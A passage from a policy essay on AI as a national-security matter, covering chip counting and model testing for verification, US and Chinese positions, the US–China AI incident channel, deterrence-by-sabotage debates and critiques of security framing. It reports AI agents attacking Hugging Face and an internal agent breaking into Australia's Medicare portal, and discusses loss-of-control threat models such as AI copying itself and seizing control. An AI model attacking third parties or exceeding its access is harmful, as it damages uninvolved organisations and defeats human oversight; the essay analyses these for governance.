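This is a good answer for the largest training runs. Belfield projected that by 2030 one run could use tens of millions of chips, which would be hard to hide. But catching smaller secret runs would require a very accurate count of chips. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in about four months. At 40% of that speed, they would need about ten months. Those 10,000 chips are less than 2% of the roughly 600,000 that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, so an inspector who lost track of 2% of them could miss a whole training run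 that would have counted as frontier in 2023.

Counting chips also works better before a model exists than afterwards, because a few chips may be enough to run a copy of a finished model. The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents that were already trained, so a perfect record of training runs would not have prevented it.

The other response is to test the models themselves. Belfield's proposed agency would start by evaluating frontier models and grow out of the existing network of national testing institutes. Similarly, Amodei has called for common tests and Guterres for common methods of verification. Testing measures what a model can do, which is what governments fear, and it can detect a dangerous model that needed little computing power.

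But the result of testing a model, unlike the weight of a plutonium sample, depends on the tester. A model may show a dangerous ability only when someone gives it the right tools and instructions, so inspectors who find nothing can't rule out dangerous abilities. Inspectors also need access, which Washington temporarily denied even to AISI in 2026. If a close ally can lose access, a UN agency with Russian and Chinese staff would have great difficulty getting it.

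The two methods would work best together, because inspectors could use chip records to decide where to look and tests to find out what a developer had built. But neither method gives governments a reason to let the inspectors in. To give them one, Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that it regulated frontier AI properly.

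That would be a strong incentive for Brazil or Indonesia, but a weak one for the countries that matter most. The United States already controls much of the chip supply chain, so other countries could not easily deny it chips. China might accept inspection in return for a secure supply of the best chips, but the United States would then have to sell its main rival the chips it has spent four years trying to withhold.

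By September 2026 Guterres had moved from using the nuclear comparison to stress a new agency to reminding the General Assembly that Cold War rivals had found ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage crises. In November he asked for direct communication channels between countries. The United States and China had already agreed in September to set up one for AI incidents. A hotline doesn't require countries to count chips or admit foreign inspectors, but it does depend on each side being willing to report its own failures and on its companies noticing them in time.

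## Why do states disagree about an international response?

In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on civilian AI, which required very little of either country. They disagree much more about rules that would bind the leading developers. American officials fear losing their country's lead, and Chinese officials fear rules that would keep China behind. Many countries with no frontier developer worry that the two will set these rules without them.

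### The American case against global rules

Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He also compared people who warn about AI to people who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

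This comparison is a weak argument because a failed climate prediction, whoever made it, is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Many of the warnings also come from people who build AI. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Altman and Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump was rejecting.

Trump had made a better argument on social media the day before. He wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised to keep the American lead over China, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. If AI will decide which country is strongest, losing the lead could be worse than many accidents. Shared rules slow down whoever obeys them, and they might slow down only the United States, because reporters, courts and whistleblowers could expose an American company that broke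 them, while foreigners would find it much harder to catch a Chinese one.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that an American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

This case leaves out domestic dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and a longer lead over China would not have stopped them. A lead could give American developers time to test their models more carefully, but they would have to use it for that.

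American policy has also changed less than Trump's language suggests. The resolution the Biden administration proposed in March 2024 was a recommendation, and Biden never offered a UN body power over American companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. But Trump doesn't oppose every international check. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he announced an effort that same week to use AI to verify that nobody was developing biological or nuclear weapons, though he gave few details.

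Trump was also less dismissive of AI's dangers in November 2026, when he visited Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" but said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By then his officials had spent two months discussing those dangers with China. He seems willing to make a deal with one rival, knowing he could abandon the deal later, but not to accept rules from a body where 193 countries vote.

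### What China's documents ask for

China has set out its position in four main documents:

| Date | Document | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Equal rights to develop AI; opposition to exclusive groups and restrictions on supply; human control of AI |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | A catalogue of risks, with technical and other measures against them |
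| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Shared infrastructure, open-source AI, help for developing countries, and support for the UN's new bodies |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Grades of risk and a new principle of preventing loss of control |

President Xi Jinping announced the 2023 initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its central claim is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. Chinese officials also wanted talks within the UN about a new institution to govern AI. In July 2025, three days after Trump published a plan to win the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The timing made it easy for governments to compare the two offers.

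The Chinese texts cover many of the same frontier risks as the British and American ones. The 2024 framework from a Chinese standards committee lists cyber attacks and the use of AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also describes a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A year later, the committee added a principle of preventing loss of control, partly to protect human survival. These texts show concern about more than censorship, but the framework is guidance and not a law, so it doesn't show how carefully Chinese developers test their models.

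Chinese officials include political stability in security. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Xi's doctrine of national security treats the security of the political system, including Communist Party rule, as its foundation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state. Companies must also undergo an official assessment if their services could sway public opinion. An American official could therefore take a joint agreement on "AI safety" to mean preventing weapons, while a Chinese official could take it to mean preventing dissent as well. The negotiators would have to specify which dangers the agreement covers.

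Economic development is also part of security in these texts. Chinese leaders argue that a country can't be secure if others can keep it technologically backward, so they see American chip controls as a security threat as well as a trade barrier. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the Security Council that some developed countries were forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology to preserve their own dominance. China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the American rules of November 2026 on renting chips abroad, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

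China's strongest argument is about fairness. The United States controls much of the chip supply, and a safety agreement that limited new models but left the chip controls alone would keep China in second place. Chinese officials have little reason to sign such an agreement, even if they take the risks seriously.

China's objection to restricting trade on national security grounds is less convincing because China does it too. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on security grounds, then suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, as Beijing was threatening to retaliate over chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China would also gain influence from a world AI body in Shanghai, and its plans don't include letting foreign inspectors into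 Chinese AI companies.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no lead in AI to protect and no realistic hope of catching up. Guterres told the Security Council in November that most states "had little say" in the AI that would shape their futures, and he feared that an AI divide would cause other divides, Xinhua reported. In September he had described an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals.

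Governments disagree about how far AI is a security matter. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, Brazil's ambassador argued that it was too early to treat a largely civilian technology mainly as a question of peace and security, and he preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly. Mozambique's ambassador was more open to security measures, saying that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

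Being left out of frontier AI can make a country less secure. Suppose a bank in Ghana uses the same software as a bank in New York. When a new model finds a flaw in that software, the American bank may be among the "trusted partners" that get early access to the model under Trump's June order. The Ghanaian bank may learn of the flaw only when the patch comes out, which is also when attackers learn of it. Its government probably can't test the model either. If the bank comes to depend on an American model, Washington could cut it off, as it cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

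Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in September that his country "does not fit in anyone's backyard" (Kelemen, 2026, *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*). He was talking about American power in Latin America, not AI, but the remark helps explain why governments like his distrust arrangements that one powerful country controls.

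Some of them also fear that safety rules would keep the countries now leading in AI permanently ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since it recognises five nuclear powers and requires every other country that joins to forgo nuclear weapons. India has never joined because it considers this discriminatory. Under Belfield's proposal to supply advanced chips only to countries that pass an inspection, the countries that already have frontier models could decide who else may build one. Limits on open-weight models would have a similar effect, because adapting such a model is often the only affordable way for a small country to have its own.

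This objection is much weaker against duties that apply only to the largest developers. A new company in Kenya would be far below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would lose nothing if OpenAI had to report incidents quickly, and Kenya's hospitals might be safer. Before the September debate, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. The United States and China did not sign, according to Gulf News.

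### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The only direct channel on AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September 2026, and their teams discussed AI during the economic talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. He hoped for a shared understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state hackers, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack. Two days later Trump mocked the idea "that robots are going to attack us".

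Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The accounts differ most on the name and on military AI, which the leaders discussed in Shenzhen in November:

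| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Incidents | A direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents | A channel for communicating about AI-related incidents |
| Topics | Shared risks, tests before release, and human judgement | AI's risks and benefits |
| Military AI | No major military operation without human involvement | AI must always stay under human control; no specific military limit |

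Trump has said he chose the name because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published in China two months later, still used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

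China has reason to avoid Trump's term. All its own policy documents use "artificial intelligence", which is broader and suits its interest in economic development, and adopting the American term would make China look like a follower. The difference is harmless if both sides have the same incidents in mind, but it could matter if American officials wanted to discuss only the most powerful models while China also wanted to discuss older models and access to technology.

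A hotline could be very useful if an AI agent from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, because Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a runaway agent, so Beijing would want proof. Washington could share the agent's records if the company handed them over quickly and was willing to let a rival see them.

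The governments have said little about how the channel would work. As of mid-November, they had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The White House said in September that the dialogue would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a date of 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting by early December, so it may have been held privately or postponed. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that probably wasn't the planned dialogue, because Caixin's article five days later described the next round as still to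 come that month.

Trade negotiations give officials regular reasons to meet, but they also make the AI talks vulnerable to other disputes. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the trade truce has a January deadline. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for the hotline could also be the ones arguing about tariffs.

The military understanding is even less certain. Bessent announced it on American television on 20 November, but neither government included it in a written statement, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary contains no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover many more operations,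 but neither side has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Why checking matters

Suppose each country can either restrain its developers or let them race. The scores below are invented and show how much each side values an outcome, with the American score first:

| | China restrains | China races |
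|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each get a payoff of 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. But if China shows restraint, the United States gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if China races, the United States gets 1 by racing instead of 0. China faces the same choice, so without a way to check on each other, both race and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

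Now suppose inspectors would catch a secret race with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats gets 1 if they catch it and 4 if they don't, which averages 4 − 3*d*. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, which is better than cheating if *d* is above one-third, so inspections can deter cheating without catching every case.

The more valuable winning is, the better inspections have to be. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, they must catch more than 78% of secret races. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything should therefore insist on very strict inspections or refuse to sign.

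Fear of losing control has the opposite effect. A government might decide that racing alone is worth only 2, because it could end up with an AI system that it can't control. Neither country would then want to cheat a partner that kept its word, but each would still need some confidence that the other would do so. If *p* is the probability that the other country restrains itself, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one-half. Fairly rough evidence, such as shared test results, might be enough. The two countries therefore disagree about inspection partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

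### Where the model fails

The table leaves out the drawbacks of inspection. Foreign inspectors might learn how a company trains its models or where its security is weak. If admitting them lowers each country's payoff by more than 2 points, both would rather race than sign, even if the inspectors would detect all cheating.

It also treats the two countries as equals. If both slow down, the leader gives up an advantage, while the follower may have to accept staying behind. China might therefore want something extra, such as chips, in return for restraint.

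Governments don't make all the decisions, either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any government choosing to race, and two governments that kept all their promises could still have an accident like that. Developers in other countries and people with copies of open-weight models aren't in the table.

"Restraint" can also be hard to define, and even harder to check. Under the military understanding, a commander might approve a whole operation, approve each strike, or spend two seconds approving whatever a machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An inspector who saw a human approve every decision might not be able to tell whether the human or the machine had made it.

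In some ways the model is too pessimistic. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, so a country that cheats can expect consequences at later meetings. Some precautions are also worth taking whatever the other side does. A developer that stops its AI agents from attacking third parties protects its own country too, and its government can require this without inspecting Chinese data centres.

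## What is gained and lost by treating AI as a security matter?

Governments mostly agree that AI affects their security, even when they can't agree on rules for it. Calling AI a security matter changes who makes the decisions and how much they have to explain, so governments can be right about the danger and still make bad policy.

### What security agencies can add

The case for treating frontier AI as a security matter is that it could do severe harm, that preventing this harm takes secret intelligence, the ability to act quickly or a large budget, and that security agencies have these while civilian ministries mostly don't.

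The evidence for the first premise is good on hacking but thinner on biological weapons and loss of control. The other two premises are easier to judge against a list of actual tasks. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, provides one. They wrote it after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, while the White House was considering how to respond.

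They want US intelligence agencies to track other countries' computing power, models and AI specialists, and to decide in advance which warning signs should trigger a response, such as tighter export controls. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would combine secret reports about attackers with what CAISI learns from companies, and pass warnings to the people who defend networks. This work needs an intelligence service because a water company can't find out on its own that a foreign spy agency has begun using a new model.

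Other items on the list don't require treating AI as a security matter. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, a basis in law and at least $84 million a year. They also want it to test models that companies use only internally, because existing agreements seem to cover only models meant for release. That request was perceptive, because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June was an internal one. But the testing needs technical experts with access to the models, and they could work for a civilian body. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly note that reporting duties like those in Biden's 2023 order are standard for drug companies and aviation, even though neither industry had to be declared a security threat first.

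Treating AI as a security matter lets governments act quickly, but it also speeds up their mistakes. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in one evening, faster than any legislature could have acted. The department then took 18 days to lift the order, and people still dispute whether it was justified.

A Canadian exercise shows how far security agencies can get by themselves. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures they discussed:

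| AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls near its current level | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced, but short of human level | People gradually lose their part in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more superintelligences that people control | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
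| One superintelligence that people control | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | International cooperation to stop anyone building it |

In three of the five scenarios, no national agency can supply the suggested response. The organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected risks, whether or not they were likely, so this isn't a forecast. CIGI's AI programme also exists to promote international governance, so its conclusion is unsurprising.

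The word "security" gave the participants little direction. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list both slow and excessive adoption of AI as security risks. They recommend removing regulations that hold adoption back, but limiting adoption in areas such as missile launches.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the security view of AI much further. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate the world with superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

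1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could respond, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. They could disrupt the project, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, and most developers have poor security.
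4. Each state therefore expects sabotage if it tries for dominance, which gives it a reason not to try.

Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyber attacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The three authors want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, rely on cyber attacks where possible, and build data centres far from cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without people should trigger sabotage.

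Critics have attacked nearly every step. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems improving themselves could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, which is possible, though nobody has seen it happen.

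Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival wrecks it. If so, it may as well try. Let *s* be the chance that the project survives sabotage, *G* the value of winning, which here is supposed to mean world domination, and *C* any extra punishment for failing. Trying is worth *sG* − (1 − *s*)*C*, so the threat works only if *C* is greater than *sG*/(1 − *s*). With a 20% chance of survival, the punishment must exceed a quarter of the value of winning. With a 50% chance, it must exceed the full value.

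MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, gives reasons to think that many AI projects would survive sabotage. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a rival, a state would have to threaten targets beyond AI, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful, because the rival has to spend money on protection and each small attack is a warning that leaves time to negotiate.

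States also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. False alarms could be as dangerous as missed bids for dominance. Suppose a country has 50 large AI projects, one of which is such a bid. If foreign spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless projects, nearly three-quarters of their alarms will be false.

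Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information makes any race dangerous, and that the threat of sabotage would at least push states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when a threat was justified.

A government that truly believed a rival was about to dominate it would be tempted to attack, as the deterrence argument holds, but that temptation won't necessarily keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. MIRI asks why states aren't openly threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects now. One likely answer is that leaders don't yet believe superintelligence is close, whatever they say about winning the AI race.

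Other researchers want stability without threats of attack. MIRI would set the limits much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would add mutual restraint and assurances.

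### Decisions that outsiders can't see

RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention. Its objection is that a few officials and companies now decide who may use the best models, on terms that nobody else can check. It expects three bad results:

- **Fragmentation:** each developer invents its own levels of access, and some security researchers don't know which kind they have been given. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it.
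- **Exclusion:** foreign governments and companies can lose access without knowing the criteria or having anywhere to appeal.
- **Capture:** without a common standard, each developer bargains with Washington alone. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request.

Defenders can reply that some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its test for dangerous hacking ability, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worried officials most.

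That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not everything else. Governments could publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long a review can last and who hears appeals. RUSI asks, for example, whether a cyber review needs the 30 days of early access in Trump's June order, or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on. RUSI admits that standards bodies are slow, so it suggests agreeing on minimum disclosures first.

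The appeals court's deference to the Pentagon in Anthropic's case suggests that courts may not provide the missing scrutiny. Treating AI as a security matter can therefore make it harder to find out whether officials are misusing that framing.

### Lower safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an AI arms race makes people accept systems they would otherwise consider unsafe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and Khlaaf has also criticised Britain's renaming of AISI.

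Khlaaf and West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed ways to state how much risk the public should bear, even though the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a much lower target for designers. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and let society decide which ones are acceptable. Khlaaf and West think AI companies have taken over that decision and are using competition with China to justify doing so.

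Starr's upper limit was not strict, but it was a number people could see and dispute. Frontier AI has no equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would define how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports Khlaaf and West's argument, because officials objected to the company's limits on autonomous weapons. But the dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon would have used an untested Claude in such weapons.

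Defenders of the security framing can answer that security concerns have also raised standards. Biden used a defence law to make developers report their safety tests, and security worries are the main reason AISI examines models for help with weapons and hacking. Military planners can add that soldiers may die if an enemy has better AI. Khlaaf and West reply that unreliable AI would weaken the armed forces, because adversaries could exploit its flaws. Field trials could help show whether a particular system would strengthen or weaken them, but not how many deaths from error are acceptable.

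Khlaaf and West are less fair when they group AI safety organisations with companies that want faster military adoption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota oppose building superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They separate expert estimates from political decisions, much as Starr did.

### Feeding a race

How officials talk about AI depends partly on where they work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that "militarization" made up 43.7% of the labels they gave to a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. They found no security argument in a 2024 State Department statement. They attribute such differences mainly to each body's mandate, and possibly to the president's politics, although one of Trump's 2020 orders didn't fit that pattern.

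If an agency's job predicts how it describes AI, its description is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. But agencies are supposed to notice threats in their own field, and a report about national security will naturally discuss the military. The study explains why officials use different words, but it doesn't show which officials are right.

The choice of words may still affect what governments do. Leaders who believe AI will determine which country is strongest want to get it first, and rushing makes them less careful. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will probably intensify as AGI gets closer. Frelinger and Mueller consider an all-out race itself a national security risk for the United States.

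American politicians have used the race as a reason to reject restrictions. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, recounts that in September 2026 Trump answered a question about slowing down by talking about the American lead over China. Vice President JD Vance called companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". In late 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

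In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver who is certain the other won't swerve should give way, because a crash is the worst result for both. Each driver therefore gains by seeming reckless. Publicly promising to win the AI race could likewise push the other side to give way, but it is disastrous if both sides do it and mean it.

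Defenders reply that the race would exist anyway. AI companies compete for customers, and China published a national plan for AI in 2017, long before Western leaders warned about frontier models. Security concerns can also bring rivals together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for selfish security reasons before they negotiated a treaty against them.

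Both sides are partly right, because the effect of treating AI as a security matter depends on whether leaders mainly fear the technology or a rival. The objection to this approach therefore applies much more strongly to Trump's talk of winning than to AISI's tests.

### Crowding out other harms

Governments have limited money and attention, so a focus on security could leave less for addressing discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that treating AI as a threat can divert resources from other social priorities. They studied language, not budgets, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

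There is some evidence that treating AI as a security matter draws attention and money away from other concerns. AISI set aside the issue of bias when it changed its name, and Britain's October 2026 package has far more money for protection than for work on how AI will change jobs. But the difference in funding may not reflect priorities, because laboratories cost more than policy research and other budgets may also pay for help with jobs.

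Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry is so absorbed in imaginary doomsday scenarios that it has neglected a real danger between two nuclear powers. On this view, dramatic warnings can draw attention away from other security problems too.

Defenders of the security framing can point out that governments can address both security risks and other harms. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers fundamental rights as well as catastrophic risks. Where governments have dropped other harms, security may not be the reason. Trump's officials removed diversity from their AI priorities because they opposed diversity policies, and they would probably have done so even if AI models could not hack.

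This reply is less convincing for surveillance, because a security framing can cause it directly. Officials looking for dangerous uses of AI have a reason to monitor its users. *The canary in the AI coal mine*, an opinion article in Business Standard, warns that governments often invoke national security to expand their authority in unstable times. Mass surveillance was also one of the issues in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

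### What would change people's minds

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check. Others would remain if everyone agreed on the facts:

| Dispute | Turns on | Would support the framing | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do security agencies protect people better? | Evidence | Secret warnings let defenders fix flaws before attacks | Outsiders keep finding dangers that the agencies missed |
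| Would threats of sabotage keep the peace? | Evidence | Rivals accept inspections and drop risky projects | Rivals hide projects, or attack after false alarms |
| Does the framing lower safety standards? | Evidence about standards; values about acceptable risk | Military AI has to pass independent tests as strict as those for aircraft | Officials waive tests and give competition with China as the reason |
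| Does it feed a race? | Evidence, though causes are hard to separate | Security officials delay a risky model even though a rival is catching up | Governments drop safety rules after a rival's success |
| Does it crowd out other harms? | Evidence about budgets; values about priorities | Spending on discrimination and jobs holds up as security spending grows | It falls most in the countries that stress security most |
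| How much secrecy is acceptable? | Mostly values | Secret reviews prove accurate when judges or auditors check them | Officials use secrecy to hide favouritism or mistakes |

Secrecy makes several of these tests hard to run. An agency that prevents an attack may be unable to say so, and the public sees only its failures. Secrecy also protects an agency from embarrassment when it exaggerates a threat. Legislators or judges with security clearance could check a sample of past warnings and publish how many proved correct.

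### Who benefits

Developers gain when AI is treated as a security matter. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and RUSI thinks that giving the US government early access can help a company keep competitors out. According to Business Standard, American companies' main argument against regulation is that it would help China. Security warnings can also hurt developers, as Anthropic found when its models went offline.

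Defence suppliers have a simpler interest. Suppliers planning a sovereign British model will find it easier to get public money if ministers consider foreign models a security risk. Intelligence agencies gain budgets and powers, and the think tanks that write about the danger gain influence and often funding. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang's former company had Pentagon contracts.

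People who play down the danger have interests too. When Yann LeCun dismissed existential risk at the Security Council, he worked for Meta, which published open-weight models. The Trump administration wants American companies to grow quickly. Having such interests doesn't disprove either side's claims.

A warning should persuade people less when its source stands to gain from it, and the difference can be calculated. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A neutral tester would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the tester's warning raises the probability to 69%. A company that profits from fear might warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, so its warning raises the probability to only 27%.

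A company's warning is much weaker evidence of a danger when the company stands to gain from giving it, but the company's motive doesn't make the danger less likely. Evidence that others can check doesn't depend on that motive. Anthropic gained publicity when it revealed Mythos Preview, but the Firefox bugs that Mozilla's engineers fixed were real.
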